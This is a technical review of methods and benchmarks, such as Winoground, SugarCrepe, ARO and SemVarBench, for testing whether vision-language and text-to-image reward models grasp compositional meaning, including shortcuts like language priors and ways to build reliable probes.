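Zhu, Sun and colleagues also used 100 of their pairs to check automatic metrics, including three reward models of the time. They used four generators to make one image each per sentence, and collected human ratings. The table gives their results for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The DSG metric breaks a prompt into questions for a question-answering model, while the VPEval metric uses tools such as object detectors.

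| Metric | Rank correlation with human ratings (first / second sentences) | Prefers the matching image for both sentences | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.29 / 0.20 | 6% | 0.04 |
| PickScore | 0.19 / 0.21 | 10% | 0.08 |
| ImageReward | 0.37 / 0.40 | 7% | 0.05 |
| DSG | 0.41 / 0.38 | 52% | 1.08 |
| VPEval | 0.15 / 0.16 | 80% | 8.57 |

The third column is the same measure as Winoground's image score, on which random scoring would give 25%. The three fast metrics score far below that, and the researchers concluded that they only weakly distinguish the scenes in a pair.

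However, the figures are poor evidence about meaning. As with any image score, the more attractive image can score higher for both sentences. The generators also got many scenes wrong. Even the later Stable Diffusion XL drew its subject moving away from a fence when the prompt said towards it. If both images show the same scene, no metric can choose correctly between them. To limit this problem, the researchers counted only pairs in which both matching images scored above a threshold, but they applied the threshold to each metric's own scores, so each metric was tested on a different set of pairs. VPEval separates the images best but agrees with people least, which is another reason to doubt these figures. The researchers chose DSG for the rest of their study.

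### Converting question-answering data

Datasets for visual question answering already contain images with verified facts about them. Su and colleagues turned five of these datasets into pairs of prompts that share an image, without generating images or paying annotators. The true prompt in each pair states a recorded fact, and a rule generates the false one.

| Dataset | Images | Rule for the false prompt | Pairs |
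|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | computer-rendered geometric shapes | swap attributes between two objects | 8,750 |
| SpatialSense | photographs from Flickr | invert the spatial relation | 9,712 |
| VSR | photographs from MS COCO | invert the spatial relation | 6,664 |
| TallyQA | complex real scenes | add or subtract one from the count | 10,318 |
| ColorSwap | AI-generated pictures | use the other caption of the pair | 2,000 |

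For TallyQA, the conversion first turns a question and its answer into a caption. "How many dogs are there?" with the answer "four" would become "There are four dogs", and the false version would have three or five. For the two spatial datasets, Su and colleagues inverted only relations with a meaningful opposite, such as left and right. ColorSwap, the source of the mug prompts, needs no editing because each caption already has a partner with the colours exchanged, and that partner has its own picture.

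A rule that edits the caption's wording can produce a prompt that is meant to be false but is still true of the picture. If a CLEVR caption mentions a red cube and a blue sphere, swapping the colours gives a blue cube and a red sphere, which a crowded scene may also contain. A program can catch such cases in CLEVR because every scene comes with a full list of its objects, but photographs have no such list. Spatial prompts can also be ambiguous. "In front of the car" can mean nearer to the camera or nearer to the car's bonnet, so for some pictures the original and its inversion are both defensible.

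TallyQA's recorded answers can be wrong because people miscount busy scenes, often by one, and the contrasting prompt also changes the count by one. If the recorded answer is five but the picture shows six, the prompt that says six may be labeled incorrect, and a model that counts correctly would be marked wrong.

### Pairs written by language models

A language model can write an alternative for almost any prompt, including long ones that no template fits. In *Progressive Compositionality in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write the prompts for ConPair, a dataset of about 15,000 pairs for training image generators. GPT-4 worked from seed prompts and templates and wrote prompts in eight categories. To make the negative prompt for a scene with two objects, it swapped either the objects or their attributes, whichever made more sense.

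One published negative describes the same scene as its prompt. The prompt is "A blue backpack and a yellow purse", and the negative is "A yellow purse and a blue backpack". Swapping only the colours or only the objects would have changed the scene, but the negative swaps both, which changes only the order. A reward model should give the two prompts nearly the same score, and a probe that included this pair would at random mark half of the models that do so as wrong.

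Han and colleagues generated 10 to 20 candidate images per prompt. To check them, they had a language model break the prompt into questions and a vision-language model answer those questions for each image. An image passed if all the answers were right or, for complex prompts, if enough of them were. Three people then reviewed pairs at random and removed 647 that were plainly invalid. None of the automatic steps compares the two prompts with each other, so a prompt that only rewords the other can get through. Filtering with a vision-language model also removes the cases that model gets wrong, so the remaining cases will be too easy for reward models built on similar networks.

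The recipe with the most detail comes from Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*. They needed alternatives for any prompt in order to correct a reward model's score by comparison, a method they call TextNorm. For simple prompts they consider a rule sufficient: if the prompt asks for two dogs, the alternatives ask for other numbers of dogs. For the rest they used GPT-4, in four steps:

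1. Assign the prompt to one or more of eight categories: text, style, composition, counting, creative, location, colours and spatial. "A black colored car" goes under both colours and counting.
2. Write an instruction that asks for captions different from the original, with the same subject matter and with reference to known failures of image generators.
3. Add worked examples for each assigned category, with an original prompt and its contrasting captions.
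4. Send the prompt to GPT-4 with the temperature at 0, so that it nearly always picks the most probable next word, and with a mild penalty of 0.2 on repeated words.

The penalty is an odd choice here, because a close contrast has to repeat most of the original's words. A larger weakness is that the instruction never requires the new caption to be false for a picture that correctly matches the original. The examples are GPT-4's only guide to what counts as a contrast, and they are mixed.

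Of the 65 example captions across the eight categories, forty belong to two prompts, "A heart made of chocolate" and "A glowing mushroom in the forest". All forty replace the main object, as in "a star made of caramel", so a model that recognises hearts and mushrooms can reject them all. The counting examples are closer contrasts, in which four cars become two, three, five or six. For "A blue bird and a brown bear", the alternatives include a blue bear and a brown bear with "no bird in sight", but not the obvious swap, a brown bird and a blue bear. No caption simply rearranges the words of its original, so GPT-4 gets no example of the edit that tests composition most strictly.

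### Contradictory, entailed and unrelated prompts

Kim and colleagues' examples for the prompt "An umbrella on top of a spoon" include "A spoon." and "An umbrella." The original prompt entails both, meaning that they are true of any picture that matches it. Two prompts contradict each other if no single scene can fit both.

| Alternative to "An umbrella on top of a spoon" | Relation to the original | Correct score | What the comparison can show |
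|---|---|---|---|
| "A spoon on top of an umbrella" | contradictory, same words | lower | whether word order affects the score |
| "An umbrella at the bottom of a spoon" | contradictory, one phrase changed | lower | whether the relation affects the score |
| "Two umbrellas on top of a spoon" | more demanding, false if there is one umbrella | lower | whether number affects the score |
| "A spoon." | entailed | depends on what the score measures | completeness |
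| "A radiant star in the night sky" | unrelated | much lower | whether the score responds to the subject |

The correct score for the entailed prompt depends on what the score measures. Some scores, such as VQAScore, are the probability that the picture shows what the prompt describes. Every picture with an umbrella on top of a spoon has a spoon in it, so a perfect model of this kind would score "A spoon" at least as high as the longer prompt. A cosine score measures how close the picture and the text are overall, so a good cosine model should usually score the longer prompt higher, because it accounts for more of the picture. A probe that counts only one of these orderings as correct penalises one of the two designs for working as intended.

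Entailed prompts can show whether something is missing from a picture. Kim and colleagues apply their alternative prompts to generated pictures, and generators commonly leave out an object. If the picture shows a spoon but no umbrella, "A spoon" is true and the full prompt is false, so the short prompt should score higher. They report scores for "a deer and an orange" and for "a deer" on two sample images. ImageReward gave the prompts 1.750 and −0.028 on the first image, and 0.377 and 1.097 on the second. The shorter prompt scored higher on the second image, as it should if the picture has no orange. The same two prompts can therefore test for contradiction on one image and for completeness on another, and someone has to look at the image to tell which.

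Prompts that seem to contradict each other can both be true of the same picture. For example, "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid" can't both describe a single mug, but they can both describe a picture of two mugs. A probe needs a prompt that is false of the particular picture, and choosing a contradictory sentence makes that likely but doesn't guarantee it.

An unrelated prompt is nearly always false, and nearly every model scores it low. It is useful for checking the software, because a scorer that ranks the night sky prompt above the umbrella prompt probably has its inputs mixed up. But it gives almost no information about composition, and averaging such easy pairs with hard ones raises every model's accuracy. When Kim and colleagues corrected PickScore using random prompts as the alternatives, the corrected score separated good images from bad ones less well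 than the raw score.

### Building a probe

The steps below produce a probe of 400 pairs, with "A man in a purple shirt is carrying a brown suitcase" as the example.

1. *Choose one ability.* The suitcase prompt tests attribute binding. With 400 independent pairs, the standard error for a model that guesses is 2.5 points, so an accuracy of 55% is just distinguishable from chance. A probe that divides 400 pairs among four abilities has a standard error of 5 points for each, so someone who wants separate results should write 400 pairs per ability.

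2. *Write the edit.* Exchange "purple" and "brown" and leave everything else alone, including the articles if they still fit. Then read the result for a second change that cancels the first. "A brown suitcase is with a man in a purple shirt" has moved both colours along with their nouns, so it is still true.

3. *Confirm that the false prompt is false of the image.* Turn both prompts into questions: What colour is the shirt? What colour is the suitcase? Is there anyone else with a suitcase? A second traveller in a brown shirt with a purple case makes both prompts true, and the image has to go. So does one in which the suitcase is a dark maroon that some people would call purple. A vision-language model can do the first sorting, but a person should decide the doubtful cases.

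4. *Balance naturalness.* Brown suitcases are more common than purple ones, so the true prompt probably reads as more ordinary. The best remedy is a second image, of a man in a brown shirt with a purple suitcase, used with the same two prompts, so that a fixed preference for one wording earns only 50%. The 400 pairs then form 200 sets of two images. If no second image is available, a language model can estimate how probable each sentence is as text, and the builder can select pairs so that the more probable sentence is the false one half the time.

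5. *Have people check.* Show each image and its prompts to three people who didn't write them, with the prompts in random order, and ask about each prompt separately: is it true of this picture? A forced choice between the two would hide pairs in which both are true. Keep a pair if all three accept the true prompt and reject the false one. In Winoground-T2I about one draft in four survived filtering, and at that rate 400 pairs would take almost 1,700 drafts. Careful writing by hand should waste fewer.

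6. *Add paraphrases.* Write at least one more true prompt for each image, such as "A brown suitcase, carried by a man in a purple shirt". This one is useful because it mentions brown before purple, as the false prompt does. If a model scores the original above the false prompt but the paraphrase below it, it may be responding to the order of the colour words. Have the same three people check the paraphrases, and save every score the model gives as well as which prompt won.

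## When a pass or a failure misleads

A reward model can pass a probe without using the picture, and it can fail one because the picture is blurred or the sentence is odd. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from tests of CLIP-type models and VLMs. Like the reward-model probes, those tests pair one image with a true and a false caption, so a fault in the items affects reward models too.

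### Passing without the image

By 2023 researchers had several large benchmarks for compositional meaning, including VL-CheckList, ARO and CREPE. Programs generated the false captions in these three by replacing a word, swapping two words or shuffling the whole sentence. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the true and false captions to two text-only models. Vera estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other model checks grammar. On nine of ten tasks, at least one of them picked the true caption more often than any of 17 CLIP models that had the picture. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for six of the tasks.

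| Task | Random choice | Better text-only model | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 50 | 61.7 | 53.9 |
| ARO, attributes | 50 | 82.6 | 63.4 |
| ARO, word order in COCO captions | 20 | 74.3 | 44.9 |
| CREPE, swaps | 16.7 | 70.8 | 32.7 |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 50 | 85.7 | 77.0 |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 50 | 82.5 | 87.9 |

The wording of the captions accounts for these numbers. ARO includes "The grass is eating the horse", which should test whether a model can tell who is doing what to whom, but anyone who knows that horses eat grass can reject it without a picture. Some shuffled captions aren't grammatical sentences, so a model could score 74% on the word-order task by understanding composition or only by recognising bad grammar.

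SugarCrepe replaces these captions in three stages. First, ChatGPT rewrote true captions from COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions, with instructions to keep them fluent and sensible. To replace a word, it found candidate words, generated a substitute at a high temperature for variety, and wrote the new sentence at temperature 0. To make a swap, it first had to answer whether any sensible swap existed. The older rules turned "Man swinging tennis racket while group of people watches" into the nonsensical "Group swinging tennis racket while man of people watches". ChatGPT moved the whole phrase "group of people", so that a group of people swings the racket while a man watches.

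In the second stage, people compared the new captions with the pictures and removed any that were still true. For example, changing "child" to "girl" in a caption about a man and a child on a sofa may not make it false.

The third stage balances what remains. For each pair, Hsieh and colleagues calculated two gaps:

g₁ = Vera(true caption) − Vera(false caption)
g₂ = Grammar(true caption) − Grammar(false caption)

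Both gaps lie between −1 and 1, so each pair is a point in a square. The researchers divided the square into 100 × 100 cells, matched each cell with its mirror image through the centre, and kept equal numbers of pairs from the two cells. For example, if the true caption is more plausible by a certain margin in 30 pairs, and the false caption is more plausible by the same margin in only 10, they would remove 20 of the 30. This procedure guarantees that both text-only models score about 50% on the remaining pairs.

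The final set has 7,512 pairs: 3,846 with a replaced word, 2,754 with an added word and 912 with a swap. An average over the whole set therefore mostly reflects replacements and additions, which are the easier edits. Hsieh and colleagues left out negation because "no" and "not" would reveal which caption is false.

The new pairs also changed the assessment of earlier methods. NegCLIP, which is CLIP trained further on false captions generated by rules, had seemed to improve composition a great deal. Hsieh and colleagues trained several versions on COCO and tested them on both the old rule-generated swaps and SugarCrepe's.

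| Further training of CLIP | Rule-made swaps | SugarCrepe swaps |
|---|---|---|
| True captions only | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| With rule-made swaps | 94.5% | 76.2% |
| With rule-made negations | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| Humans, for comparison | 100% | 99.5% |

Training on swaps raised the score by 26 points on the old test and 5 on the new one. The version trained on negations reached 99.5% on negated captions but gained nothing on swaps, so it had probably learned that "no" and "not" mark a false caption. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that NegCLIP had mostly learned to recognise traces left by the rules. The 5-point gain may be real, but it is far smaller than originally claimed.

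### The language prior and its correction

SugarCrepe removes the two shortcuts that its builders measured, and they acknowledge that others may remain. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, found one with BLIP, which can write captions as well as compare them with images. A model of this kind gives each word of a caption a probability, based on the picture and the words before it. The probability of the whole caption c for the picture x is the product

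P(c | x) = P(c₁ | x) · P(c₂ | c₁, x) · … · P(c_m | c₁, …, c_(m−1), x),

where c₁ to c_m are the caption's words or word parts. Lin and colleagues use the geometric mean of these factors as the score, so that long captions aren't penalised just for their length.

One test of how much of the score came from the wording used random noise instead of the pictures. BLIP still preferred the true caption in 75.9% of SugarCrepe's replacements, 77.1% of its swaps and 70.9% of its additions. Its score on the swaps was higher than the 63.3% CLIP got with the real pictures. The likely reason is that people wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so the captions can differ in style even when they are equally plausible and grammatical.

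The tendency to favour some captions whatever the picture is called a language prior. Bayes' rule shows where it enters:

P(c | x) = P(x | c) · P(c) / P(x).

For a single picture, P(x) is the same for every caption, so the score combines how well the caption accounts for the picture, P(x | c), with how common the caption is, P(c). On a log scale, log P(c) has the same role as the prompt part b(c). Lin and colleagues reduce its influence by dividing:

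corrected score = P(c | x) / P(c)^α, with α between 0 and 1.

Setting α = 0 leaves the score unchanged, and setting α = 1 removes the prior completely. If common captions are true as often in the test as in the training data, the prior is useful evidence and α should be 0. If every caption is equally likely to be true, the prior is only misleading and α should be 1. Values in between suit a mixture of the two cases. The derivation assumes that pictures of a given scene look the same in training and in the test, and that only the frequency of the captions differs.

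Suppose a picture shows a man in a brown shirt with a purple suitcase, and the true caption has a probability of 0.002 given the picture. The caption with the colours swapped has 0.003, because brown suitcases are more common than purple ones. Without the picture, the probabilities are 0.0004 and 0.0012. Dividing each caption's probability with the picture by its probability without it gives 5 for the true caption and 2.5 for the false one, so this correction reverses the ranking.

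The formula uses P(c), which the model doesn't provide directly. It can be estimated by averaging P(c | x) over many training images, but a few noise images work about as well. With the best α for each method, the text score on Winoground was 36.0% using three noise images and 35.2% using 1,000 training images.

The results for BLIP show how differently the benchmarks depend on the prior.

| Test | Noise images only | α = 0 | α = 1 | Best α |
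|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, word order in Flickr captions | 99.1% | 99.5% | 44.5% | 99.5% |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 77.1% | 91.0% | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| Winoground, text score | 0%, by design | 27.5% | 33.7% | 36.6% |

On the ARO task, BLIP does almost as well with noise as with the real pictures, and most of its accuracy disappears when the prior is removed. On Winoground the prior hurts, since each caption is true of one image and false of the other. SugarCrepe is in between. Lin and colleagues list it among the benchmarks where the correction helps, but it helps only with a well-chosen α. Removing the prior completely lowers the score on the swaps by 5.5 points. A tuned α keeps as much of the prior as helps the score, so the resulting 92.4% isn't an estimate of how well BLIP would do without relying on the prior.

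The correction doesn't affect comparisons between images for one prompt, as in best-of-n selection, because P(c) cancels just as b(c) does. With LLaVA-1.5, a newer VLM, the correction raised the Winoground text score from 36.3% to 44.3% and left the image score unchanged at 37.0%.

Few reward models can write captions, but a tester can run the same check on any of them. The tester scores every prompt in the probe on a few hundred unrelated pictures, averages each prompt's scores, and counts how often the true prompt has the higher average. Unrelated photographs are probably safer than noise, since a reward model may behave strangely on inputs unlike its training data. If the true prompt has the higher average in 77% of the pairs, an accuracy of 77% on the probe itself is no evidence that the model used the pictures.

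### Marking down any edit

A false prompt is usually an edited copy of a true one. If the editing leaves traces, or if the model learned the original caption in training, the model can pass by scoring edited text lower. A paraphrase exposes this because it is also edited but still true.

Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, added a paraphrase to 4,757 SugarCrepe pairs. One picture has these three captions:

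- Original: "A tractor and two boats beside the water"
- Paraphrase: "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water"
- False caption: "A tractor and two boats far from the water"

The false caption shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does. Mistral 7B, a language model, wrote the paraphrases, and a second copy checked that each kept the original's meaning. Two experts then corrected the remaining errors.

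With c₀ for the original, c₀′ for the paraphrase and c₁ for the false caption, a model passes if

r(x, c₀) > r(x, c₁) and r(x, c₀′) > r(x, c₁).

Random scores would pass a third of the time, since each of the three captions is equally likely to come last. The first condition alone is the SugarCrepe test, which random scores would pass half the time. The next table compares the two tests, with SugarCrepe accuracy first in each cell.

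| Model | Swapped objects | Swapped attributes | Replaced relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.2% → 45.2% | 65.0% → 45.2% | 70.5% → 56.3% |
| ALBEF | 63.2% → 28.9% | 69.3% → 36.8% | 77.6% → 47.8% |
| XVLM | 64.9% → 31.1% | 74.0% → 36.5% | 77.5% → 46.2% |
| BLIP | 66.2% → 47.4% | 76.3% → 60.6% | 68.4% → 56.8% |
| NegCLIP | 75.4% → 55.3% | 76.9% → 58.0% | 74.5% → 52.3% |

Some loss is inevitable because the second test adds a condition, but the ranking of the models also changes. ALBEF and XVLM, two image-text models from before BLIP, score higher than CLIP in every column of the first test but lower in every column of the second. On swapped objects, ALBEF loses more than half its passes when the paraphrase must also outscore the false caption, and its remaining 28.9% is no better than random scoring would produce. NegCLIP leads CLIP by 4 points on replaced relations in SugarCrepe but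 trails it by 4 in SugarCrepe++, which suggests that training on false captions can make a model too sensitive to wording. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures show that the problem exists but are weak evidence about current VLMs.

Dumpala and colleagues also compared the captions with one another, without the picture. A text encoder passes this test if it places the two true captions closer to each other than either is to the false one. CLIP's encoder passed on only 19.7% of the swapped-object examples, where random similarities would give 33%. It tends to group captions by shared words, which puts the false caption next to the original.

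A model can fail on SugarCrepe++ even if it interprets all three captions correctly. "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water" is clumsier than the other two captions, so a model with a strong language prior may score it below the false one. A second image, for which c₁ is the true prompt, would help distinguish this from a failure of understanding. If the paraphrase scores low on both images, its wording is the problem. The human results don't settle the question, because the four students who scored 100% on swapped objects saw all three captions together and had to pick out the false one, which is easier than scoring each caption alone. *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024) uses a similar format for BLIP, BakLLaVA and GPT-4o, with all three captions in one question. This tests whether a VLM can choose between captions, but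 a reward model has to score a prompt without seeing the alternatives.

*Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to image generators with a benchmark called SemVarBench. Each of the benchmark's 11,454 items has an original sentence, a reordering that changes the meaning, and a reordering or light rewording that keeps it. For example, "a mouse chasing a cat" could go with "a cat chasing a mouse" and "a cat being chased by a mouse". The researchers made the items much as they had made those of Winoground-T2I. The test set has 648 items, although the paper gives 684 in places.

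A generator makes one image from each sentence: x₀ from the original c₀, x₁ from the changed sentence c₁ and x₀′ from the paraphrase c₀′. A VLM then scores how well images and sentences match, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect of changing the meaning is

V₁ = |r(x₁, c₀) − r(x₀, c₀)| + |r(x₁, c₁) − r(x₀, c₁)|.

The effect of rewording, V₀, has the same form, with x₀′ and c₀′ in place of x₁ and c₁. The final measure is κ = V₁ − V₀. A perfect generator with a perfect judge would have V₁ near 1 and V₀ near 0.

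V₁ equals the interaction D when both sentences score higher with their own image than with the other one. But V₁ uses absolute values, so it also grows when the images change at random or in the wrong direction. V₀ is subtracted because V₁ alone can make a model look more sensitive to meaning than it is. With GPT-4o as the judge, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a V₁ of 0.34 and a V₀ of 0.33, so its images changed almost as much when the meaning stayed the same as when it changed.

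Among the 13 generators, Ideogram 2 and CogView-3-Plus did best, each with a κ of 0.20. Ideogram 2 had a V₁ of 0.46 and a V₀ of 0.27. DALL-E 3 had the highest average match between sentence and image, 0.82, but a κ of only 0.13, so a generator can have a high average match and still have weak control over meaning. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Ideogram 2's κ was 0.19 for attribute values such as colour and 0.07 for relations.

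These values probably understate what the generators can do. Each sentence gets a single image, and two images from the same sentence also differ by chance, which raises V₀. The judges also add errors, since their scores for CogView-3-Plus correlated with human scores at 0.54 at most. Still, the same subtraction can be used for reward models, where no generator is involved and the image can stay fixed. The tester compares the drop from c₀ to c₁ with the change from c₀ to c₀′. If a paraphrase moves the score by 0.04 on average and a false prompt lowers it by 0.05, most of that drop comes from the change in wording rather than meaning.

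### Failing for other reasons

A low score can be as misleading as a high one. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, went through all 400 Winoground sets and tagged those that involve something besides composition. They used six tags:

- Non-compositional: the captions share words but not meanings, as with "banana split" or "fishing for compliments".
- Ambiguously correct: seen alone, at least one caption fits both images, or doesn't quite fit either.
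- Visually difficult: the deciding detail is small, blurred or in the background.
- Unusual image: the scene is unrealistic or very rare.
- Unusual text: the wording is awkward, as in "the water rests below the sail" for a picture of a boat.
- Complex reasoning: the answer depends on outside knowledge, such as what the French words "chaud" and "froid" mean, or that lizards are cold-blooded.

Only 171 sets received no tag. SemVarBench takes its templates from these.

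The non-compositional sets are the easy ones, and the only group on which CLIP beat chance on all three Winoground scores. On the 38 visually difficult sets, its group score was 0%. Many VLMs of the time shrank images to a low resolution before processing them, so the detail may have been missing from their input. The 0% could also be due to chance, since CLIP passes about 8% of all Winoground sets and at that rate would fail all 38 about one time in 25.

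Bad items don't explain the whole failure, though. CLIP did not beat chance on all three scores for the 171 untagged sets either, and Diwan and colleagues conclude that even the most straightforward items are hard for the models they tested. They then tested whether the models could handle Winoground's pictures and captions at all, by having each model find the right caption for each picture among all 800. A model can place the right caption in its top two by finding the right set, even if it can't tell that set's two captions apart.

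| Model | Right caption in the top 2 | Right caption in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.9% | 78.4% |
| UNITER | 28.7% | 55.4% |
| LXMERT | 6.9% | 15.6% |

LXMERT's failure on Winoground is weak evidence about how it handles word order, because it seldom finds even the right subject. It trained on about 180,000 different images, compared with 400 million for CLIP. CLIP usually gets close to the right subject, so more of its errors must come from confusing the two captions.

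A model may also fail because it hasn't been trained on the task. To test this, Diwan and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal vectors of LXMERT and UNITER, using 300 sets for training and 100 for testing. The classifiers received both candidates at once, as a person would. Their accuracy ranged from 48.5% to 59.5%, which largely overlapped with the range for classifiers trained on randomly altered labels. With so few examples, this result doesn't prove that the vectors lack the information, but the training didn't help. Adding paraphrases of each caption didn't help either, even though the models' vectors clearly separated the paraphrases of one caption from those of the other. The researchers suspect that the difficulty lies in combining text and image.

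A reward-model probe should test the parts before the combination. For a picture of a black mug with red liquid, "a mug" should score higher than "a bowl", and "red liquid" higher than "green liquid". The people who check the pairs should also see the picture at the size the model receives, because resizing may remove a detail that is clear in the original.

### Pairs the model may have seen

A public probe can end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test. SugarCrepe, for example, is available on GitHub as files in which each entry lists an image's filename, its caption and a "negative_caption". Training on these files would expose a model to both the questions and the answers. Developers of large VLMs rarely publish a full list of their training data, so outsiders often can't check whether a VLM, or a reward model built on it, was trained on the probe.

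A model may prefer a true caption in SugarCrepe only because it is familiar from training. The true captions come from COCO, which people had used to train image-text models for years before ChatGPT wrote the false ones. This is a text-only shortcut, so the check with unrelated pictures should reveal it. If BLIP's training data included COCO captions, familiarity may explain part of its 77.1% score on noise images. Winoground gives some protection because each caption is true for one picture and false for another, so exposure helps only if the model remembers which picture goes with which caption.

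Results from SugarCrepe++ suggest that familiarity with the source of the pictures isn't a large advantage. Dumpala and colleagues tested two versions of XVLM, one with further training on COCO and the other with further training on Flickr photographs. The test pictures come from COCO, but the COCO version scored 39.9% against the Flickr version's 45.6% on swapped objects, and 49.9% against 50.5% on swapped attributes. This comparison only covers exposure to true captions and similar pictures, so it doesn't show how a model would score after seeing the false captions with their labels.

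Training on a pair once also doesn't guarantee that a model memorizes it. Lin and colleagues took 5,000 image-text pairs from BLIP's own training data and ranked all 5,000 texts for each picture by raw caption probability. The right text came first for only 25.1% of the pictures. A model may retain little of a pair that appears once among more than 100 million, but it could retain much more of a small benchmark that appears in many copies.

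The datasets that Su and colleagues converted into pairs carry a similar risk, because a VLM may have trained on the original questions and answers. If it learned that a certain TallyQA picture has four dogs, it can reject "there are five dogs" without counting.

The most direct control is a new set of pairs, made by the same method from unpublished photographs and kept private. The tester then compares accuracy on the old and new pairs. With 400 independent pairs in each set and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so a gap of less than about 5.5 points could be chance. A larger drop suggests exposure to the old pairs, provided that the new ones aren't harder. Testing a model released before the old pairs were published helps to check this, because its accuracy should be about the same on both sets if they are equally hard.

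| Threat | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only shortcut | The true prompt usually scores higher on noise or unrelated pictures too | A text-only baseline, and a second image for which the other prompt is true |
| Sensitivity to any edit | A true paraphrase scores below the false prompt, or moves the score about as much | At least one checked paraphrase for each image |
| Failure for other reasons | The model also fails on single objects and colours, or mainly on small details and odd wording | Simple recognition prompts, and human checks at the model's image size |
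| Exposure to the pairs | Accuracy falls on new pairs made by the same recipe | Fresh, private pairs, with an older model for comparison |

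## Why vision-language models lose compositional meaning

Preference training does little to separate two prompts that the starting model scores alike. A reward model's compositional errors therefore come in large part from the CLIP-type model or VLM it started from, and from that model's training data. Most studies of these errors date from 2022 and 2023 and test CLIP-type models, so their scores are out of date, though PickScore and HPSv2 are still built on such models.

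### The ARO test

Winoground's 400 sets showed that something was wrong, but they are too few to show which relations or attributes cause the trouble. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a test with more than 50,000 items, called ARO for attribution, relation and order. Two of its parts use Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photographs in which people have labelled the objects, their properties and their relations. For each item, the researchers cropped a photograph to the smallest box that held two objects and gave it a true caption and a swapped one:

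- Relations (23,937 items, 48 relations): "the dog is behind the tree", "the tree is behind the dog".
- Attributes (28,748 items, 117 pairs of attributes): "the crouched cat and the open door", "the open cat and the crouched door".

The order test uses captions from two standard collections, COCO and Flickr30k. Each picture comes with its original caption and four scrambled versions, so random guessing is correct 20% of the time. One version shuffles only the nouns and adjectives, and another shuffles everything else. The other two split the caption into groups of three words and shuffle either the groups or the words within each group.

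| Model | Attributes (chance 50%) | Order, COCO (chance 20%) | Order, Flickr30k (chance 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62% | 46.0% | 59.5% |
| BLIP | 88% | 32.1% | 36.9% |
| XVLM | 87% | 36.2% | 47.3% |
| FLAVA | 73% | 3.9% | 12.9% |

On relations, CLIP chose the right caption for 56% of spatial items and 61% of items with verbs. BLIP got 66% and 56%. A bag-of-words scorer, which ignores word order, would get about 50% on both, and neither model did much better. FLAVA scored only 25%, so word order must affect its scores, usually in favor of the wrong caption.

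The right caption in ARO can often be identified from its wording alone, so high scores are weak evidence that a model understands compositional meaning. BLIP scored 88% on attributes, only about five points above the text-only result that Hsieh and colleagues reported. CLIP's low scores are more informative because it did badly even though the wording often favored the right caption.

BLIP scored 36.9% on the Flickr30k captions, but Lin and colleagues got 99.5% on the same task by using BLIP's caption probability as the score. The same family of models can thus be almost insensitive to word order or very sensitive to it, depending on which output serves as the score.

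### Nouns are usually enough

These models did well on the standard tests of the time, which ask a model to find a picture's caption in a large collection. Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated those tests with the words in every caption shuffled. On COCO, BLIP's first choice was right for 81.4% of the pictures with normal captions and 69.0% with shuffled ones, while CLIP fell from 50.3% to 34.1%. On Flickr30k, BLIP fell from 97.2% to 90.2% and CLIP from 78.4% to 58.7%.

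The researchers call the losses marginal, which is fair for BLIP on Flickr30k but not for CLIP on COCO, where it lost a third of its correct answers. Some of that loss may occur because scrambled text is unlike anything in the training data. Even so, CLIP found the right caption among thousands a third of the time without word order. Cutting each picture into nine pieces and rearranging them lowered scores more, but BLIP still scored 59.4% on COCO.

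Contrastive training sets the same task on a smaller scale, within each batch. Take three captions: "a black mug with red liquid", "a horse eating grass" and "a bridge over a river". The part of the loss that comes from the mug picture x₁ is

loss = −log( e^r(x₁, c₁) / (e^r(x₁, c₁) + e^r(x₁, c₂) + e^r(x₁, c₃)) ).

Suppose a bag-of-words scorer scores the mug picture 5 with a caption that has the right words and 0 with the others. The table shows each caption's probability in this batch, then after adding a fourth caption, "a red mug with black liquid".

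| Caption | Score for the mug picture | Batch of three | Batch of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| a black mug with red liquid | 5 | 98.7% | 49.7% |
| a horse eating grass | 0 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| a bridge over a river | 0 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| a red mug with black liquid | 5 | not in the batch | 49.7% |

In the first batch, the loss is 0.013. The word "mug" is enough to identify the caption, so the model would gain almost nothing by also encoding which object is black. In the second batch, the loss is 0.70, and the model can lower it only by using word order.

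Training batches rarely contain two captions with the same words in a different arrangement. CLIP trained on 400 million pairs in batches of about 32,000. Most captions have no such counterpart in the data, and those that do will land in the same random batch as their counterpart about once in 12,500 passes through the data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues hypothesize that ignoring word order is a workable shortcut for contrastive training. Their retrieval results show that the shortcut is available, and NegCLIP's further training improved the ARO scores, but they lacked the computing power to train a model from scratch on different batches.

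### What one text vector keeps

CLIP's text encoder turns a prompt into a single vector. If that vector doesn't record which animal is chasing which, comparing it with an image can't recover that information. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) measured how much of the prompt's information the vector keeps, without using images.

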